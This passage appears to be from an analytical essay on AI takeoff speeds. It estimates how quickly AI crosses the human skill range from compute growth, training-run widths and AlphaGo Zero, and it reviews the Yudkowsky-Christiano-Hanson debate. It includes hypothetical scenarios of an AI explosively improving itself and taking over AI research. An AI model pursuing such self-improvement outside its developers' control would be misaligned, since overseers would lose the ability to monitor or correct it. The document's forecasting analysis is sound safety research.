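Yudkowsky answers that the argument assumes there are no thresholds, such as the point where an AI's improvements to itself begin to compound. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He is objecting to predicting an AI's effects from its skill. W/g could still correctly give the time between two levels of skill, even if the effects on the world came all at once.

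### Why the hours in one run measure something else

If a run uses compute at a constant rate and ends exactly at the top of the range, it spends a fraction 1 − 10^(−w) of its time inside the range, where w is the single-run width in OOMs. In a 90-day run, crossing a width of 0.43 OOMs takes 57 days, 0.90 OOMs takes 79 days and 2 OOMs takes 89 days. However wide the range is, the run can't spend more than 90 days in it. AlphaGo Zero took only 25 hours to cross the range partly because its whole run lasted three days.

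Growing budgets also limit how long a run should last. A developer who needs a model by a certain date can start early on fewer machines or late on more. If the affordable rate of compute grows continuously at a rate k, and the run keeps the machines it started with, a run of length L uses an amount of compute proportional to

L · e^(−kL)

A training run that must end by a fixed date gets the most compute if it lasts 1/k years, where k is the continuous growth rate of the computing power available to a new run. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* puts k at 1.31 a year, a yearly growth factor of 3.7, which limits a run to about nine months. Most of that growth came from rising spending. If only hardware improved, the limit would be about three and a half years.

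The longest run worth starting lasts 1/k, and in that time the budget grows by a factor of e, or 0.43 OOMs. Crossing a family width above 0.43 OOMs therefore takes longer than that run, whatever the growth rate. A width of 1.6 OOMs takes 3.6 times as long.

The limit is rough. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* gives 5.4 months for the case where algorithms also improve, and argues that several of the model's assumptions are false. For example, a developer who can add machines partway through a run has less reason to wait before starting.

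### A worked example

With fixed algorithms and compute that grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, the time to cross a range of 1.9 SDs depends on how many SDs of skill each OOM adds. At 4.5 SDs per OOM, roughly the rate in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, the range is 0.42 OOMs wide and takes about 0.6 years to cross. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, the estimate from successive language models, it is 1.58 OOMs wide and takes about 2.3 years.

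These inputs come from different domains, a board game and exams for people, so the example shows how sensitive the answer is to the rate and isn't a forecast. The 4.5 also comes from a single run, but the formula needs a family width. The rough correction for AlphaGo Zero's large early network widens the range to 0.64 OOMs and raises the shorter time from seven months to eleven.

How fast a developer crosses the range depends about as much on the growth rate of effective compute as on the choice between a corrected and an uncorrected width. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year.

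| Yearly growth | OOMs per year | Years at 4.5 SDs per OOM | Years at 1.2 SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times (Epoch AI, training compute) | 0.57 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 times (the example) | 0.70 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 15 times (Redwood Research, effective compute) | 1.18 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

Growth may also speed up during the crossing. If the rate doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 OOMs a year halfway through a width of 1.58 OOMs, the crossing time would fall from 2.3 years to 1.7. The Open Philanthropy report simulates this kind of change for its gap of 4 OOMs between partial and full automation of cognitive tasks. Its median crossing time is three years, an average of 1.3 OOMs a year, compared with almost six years at a constant 0.7.

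The crossing can also be timed directly, without using a width. Redwood Research suggests timing how long AI takes to cover the 3 SDs between an AI company's median employee and its best few researchers, then extrapolating. In its illustration, AI takes two years, which is 1.5 SDs a year. Multiplying its estimates of 1.2 SDs per OOM and about 1.2 OOMs a year gives about 1.4 SDs a year, which is consistent with the illustration. The method only works once AI has nearly finished crossing the range. It also needs a correction if AI has already accelerated the research, so that a year of progress at three times the old speed counts as three years.

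### Where the argument weakens

The family width describes models that developers could train, but outsiders see a jump if nobody trains the smaller ones. Suppose a developer trains one new model for every tenfold increase in compute. If the range is 0.42 OOMs wide, there is a 42% chance that one of these models lands inside it; otherwise the developer goes from below the range to above it in one step. If the range is 1.58 OOMs wide, at least one model always lands inside, and more than half the time two do. The family width still determines how soon the developer could have reached the bottom of the range, but the spacing between models determines what outsiders see. If a developer's first serious attempt is a single large run, that run's checkpoints are the only models inside the range, so the single-run width applies.

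A jump in the budget has a similar effect. The family width still applies, but the developer crosses part or all of it at once. Christiano describes OpenAI as spending 100 times more on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, which is 2 OOMs and enough to cross either width in the worked example. He told Yudkowsky that his view would move towards a fast takeoff if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

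New methods are harder to fit into the formula. A method that makes every operation more effective by the same factor at all skill levels raises the developer's effective compute and leaves the family width unchanged. But a method might also reach levels that no affordable model could reach before. In that case, the old family has no model at the top of the range, and no models have yet been trained with the new method. The first large run with the new method may cross the whole range during training, so its single-run width is the one that matters. Others could later train smaller models with the same method, which would reveal the family width, but too late to give warning.

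Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how often this happens at the frontier. Yudkowsky imagines a system that works only after someone tells its developers about a trick such as batch normalisation, which stabilises the training of neural networks. Christiano expects this to happen all the time in individual projects but rarely to the best systems, because their developers have already made the easy improvements.

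Some developers may keep training one model and release it at intervals. Both milestones then come from the same run, so the single-run width applies, even if each release gets its own short cooldown. A small width doesn't guarantee a fast crossing in this case. If the model takes six months to reach the bottom of the range and training continues on the same machines, it reaches the top ten months later with a width of 0.43 OOMs. With a width of 0.90 OOMs, it needs eight times as much compute in total and takes another 42 months. If the developer instead increases its computing capacity fivefold a year, the crossing times fall to about six and 14 months. Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly even if the releases look like separate steps, with the size of each step depending on arbitrary decisions about when to release.

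When a developer trains a language model further with reinforcement learning, the width of the range depends on which compute is counted. Suppose the language model took 100 units of compute to train, and reinforcement learning then brings it to the bottom of the range after 1 unit and to the top after 10. The width is log10(110/101), or 0.04 OOMs, in total compute, but 1 OOM in reinforcement learning compute.

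The larger figure is more useful for predicting how one such run will progress, because the compute for the base model is the same at both ends. The time between models can still be very short, because a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes only 9 more units, so the developer doesn't have to wait for its total budget to grow. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of that budget, its growth has to slow to the rate of the whole budget.

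Successive models built this way from one base all have the same number of parameters, so they don't form a full family. Comparing them gives something close to a single-run width with finished checkpoints, even if the developer trains each one separately to the end of its own schedule. The family width applies again when the developer also trains new base models of different sizes.

Finally, a developer may use a checkpoint internally before the run ends. The single-run width then determines how quickly the staff's tool improves. In most cases the staff already have a finished model from an earlier run, so the checkpoint becomes useful only once it is better than that model. With fivefold yearly growth and the exponents of 1/3 from the earlier example, a compute-optimal run matches last year's best model after about 24% of its compute, or somewhat later if the unfinished learning-rate schedule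 makes the checkpoint worse. For roughly the last 68 days of a 90-day run, the developer's best model would be one that outsiders have not seen.

Internal use could also change the growth rate. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a laboratory's AI helps build a better version of itself, and the excited developers give the project ten times as much computing time. Christiano replies that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have taken off first. His reply assumes that somebody had trained the earlier system and used it to improve itself.

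### What AlphaGo Zero shows about takeoff

Yudkowsky gave his interpretation of AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in October 2017. "Foom" is his word for a very sudden gain in AI capability. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario as a small team's system improving itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Yudkowsky had argued for years that something like this could happen, while the economist Robin Hanson had argued that AI would advance as many companies slowly accumulated specialised knowledge and components.

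Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side on three grounds:

- It discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger as a result.
- One laboratory got far ahead with a simple design, without needing components from a wide market of suppliers.
- In two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so far above people that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest.

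His main point about speed is the last of these, the calendar time between different programs. That time reflects the effects of new methods, more compute and a larger team, so it is neither a single-run width nor a family width. He also contrasts three days of self-play with the centuries people needed to learn the game. That comparison starts from no knowledge, well below the human range that Redwood Research measured. He acknowledges that Go is a closed system that allows self-play and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI.

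In *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?*, a reply listed on the wiki page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson accepts that simple tools can be superhuman at specific tasks and regards AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He doubts that a few of these tools could do most of the work in an economy. His objection is about how many different skills one system can gain at once, so it would stand even if AlphaGo Zero had crossed the human range in Go in an hour.

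Christiano objected that beating the best human at Go was not a large break in the trend. In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he pointed out that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and had reached 4 or 5 dan amateur by 2012. A stone here is a fixed difference in Elo, about 230 points by DeepMind's conversion. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was another 4 or 5 stones stronger, and he attributes one of those stones to the greater compute it used during play. By his account, the best human was only one or two stones above that version.

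AlphaGo Zero was well ahead of the trend. Christiano, who refers to it as AlphaZero, first estimated that it was about five or six years ahead, then recalculated using Elo ratings. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At that rate, the gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and something for inflated self-play ratings, and settled on a best guess of about ten years, which he called "a lot bigger than 5".

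At the same trend of 200 points a year, gaining the 1,600 points between Redwood Research's two marks would take eight years. AlphaGo Zero gained them in 25 hours. Separate versions also improved faster than the trend. AlphaGo's rating rose by about 600 points in the five months between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, a gain that would have taken three years at the earlier rate.

Christiano and colleagues also argued about the measure. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones in hindsight because they made progress look smooth. He thought that going from 5 dan amateur to 9 dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and doubted that the programs of 2012 had really been 5 dan. Christiano answered that stones were Elo under another name, and that the trend graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. The graph's date settles the objection about hindsight, but not the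 doubt about how strong the earlier programs were.

Christiano attributes the jump to the lack of earlier investment. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory began working on the problem with far more engineers and compute. In his exchange with Yudkowsky, he used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe what happens when investment in a field changes this way, and said that even then the jump equals only a few years of progress. He doesn't expect such a jump in a field where many companies already spend as much as they can.

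Yudkowsky replies that a small change in method can be enough to break a trend. AlphaGo combined mostly familiar techniques and still did so, and nobody could have drawn a smooth line through its predecessors' playing strength. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, asks whether progress was also abrupt inside DeepMind. If its researchers tried many designs before the published one, their own records might show gradual improvement. DeepMind released results for only a handful of versions, so the public record is too sparse to tell.

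AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a new method can cross the upper human range in a single run, at least in a game with clear rules and unlimited practice. It is much weaker evidence about a developer that scales up a known method, because that developer will usually have trained weaker models first. Christiano accepts that if AI research by AI progressed like AlphaZero, takeoff would be extremely fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The disagreement is mainly about whether the first AI able to take over AI research will come from a new method or from scaling up a known one.

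### Warning for outsiders and change during training

The family width determines how much warning earlier models can give, but outsiders get less than W/g years. They learn about the weak-human model only when the developer releases it, and the champion-level model may exist before they hear of it. In the worked example, suppose the developer releases its first weak-human model six months after training ends. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, outsiders then have about 21 months before the champion-level model finishes training, and at 4.5 they have about one month.

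A single training run can cross the human range in months even if a developer's separately trained models take years to cross it. Suppose the separately trained models gain 1.2 SDs per OOM of training compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, they need 2.3 years to gain 1.9 SDs. By the loss formula for language models, a champion-level model may gain up to twice as much skill per OOM during its own training if it is far too large for the compute used so far during most of the run. At twice the rate, a 90-day run that ends at the top of the range would pass the bottom on day 15 and cover the same 1.9 SDs in the remaining 75 days.

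This affects how often developers should test a model during training. Skill grows with the logarithm of compute, so a model trained at a constant rate of compute improves fastest soon after it enters the range. To catch every gain of 0.25 SDs in this run, the developer would have to test each time total compute rose by 27%. The tests would be four days apart at the bottom of the range and 19 days apart near the top. At AlphaGo Zero's rate of improvement, the developer would have to test each time compute rose by 14%.
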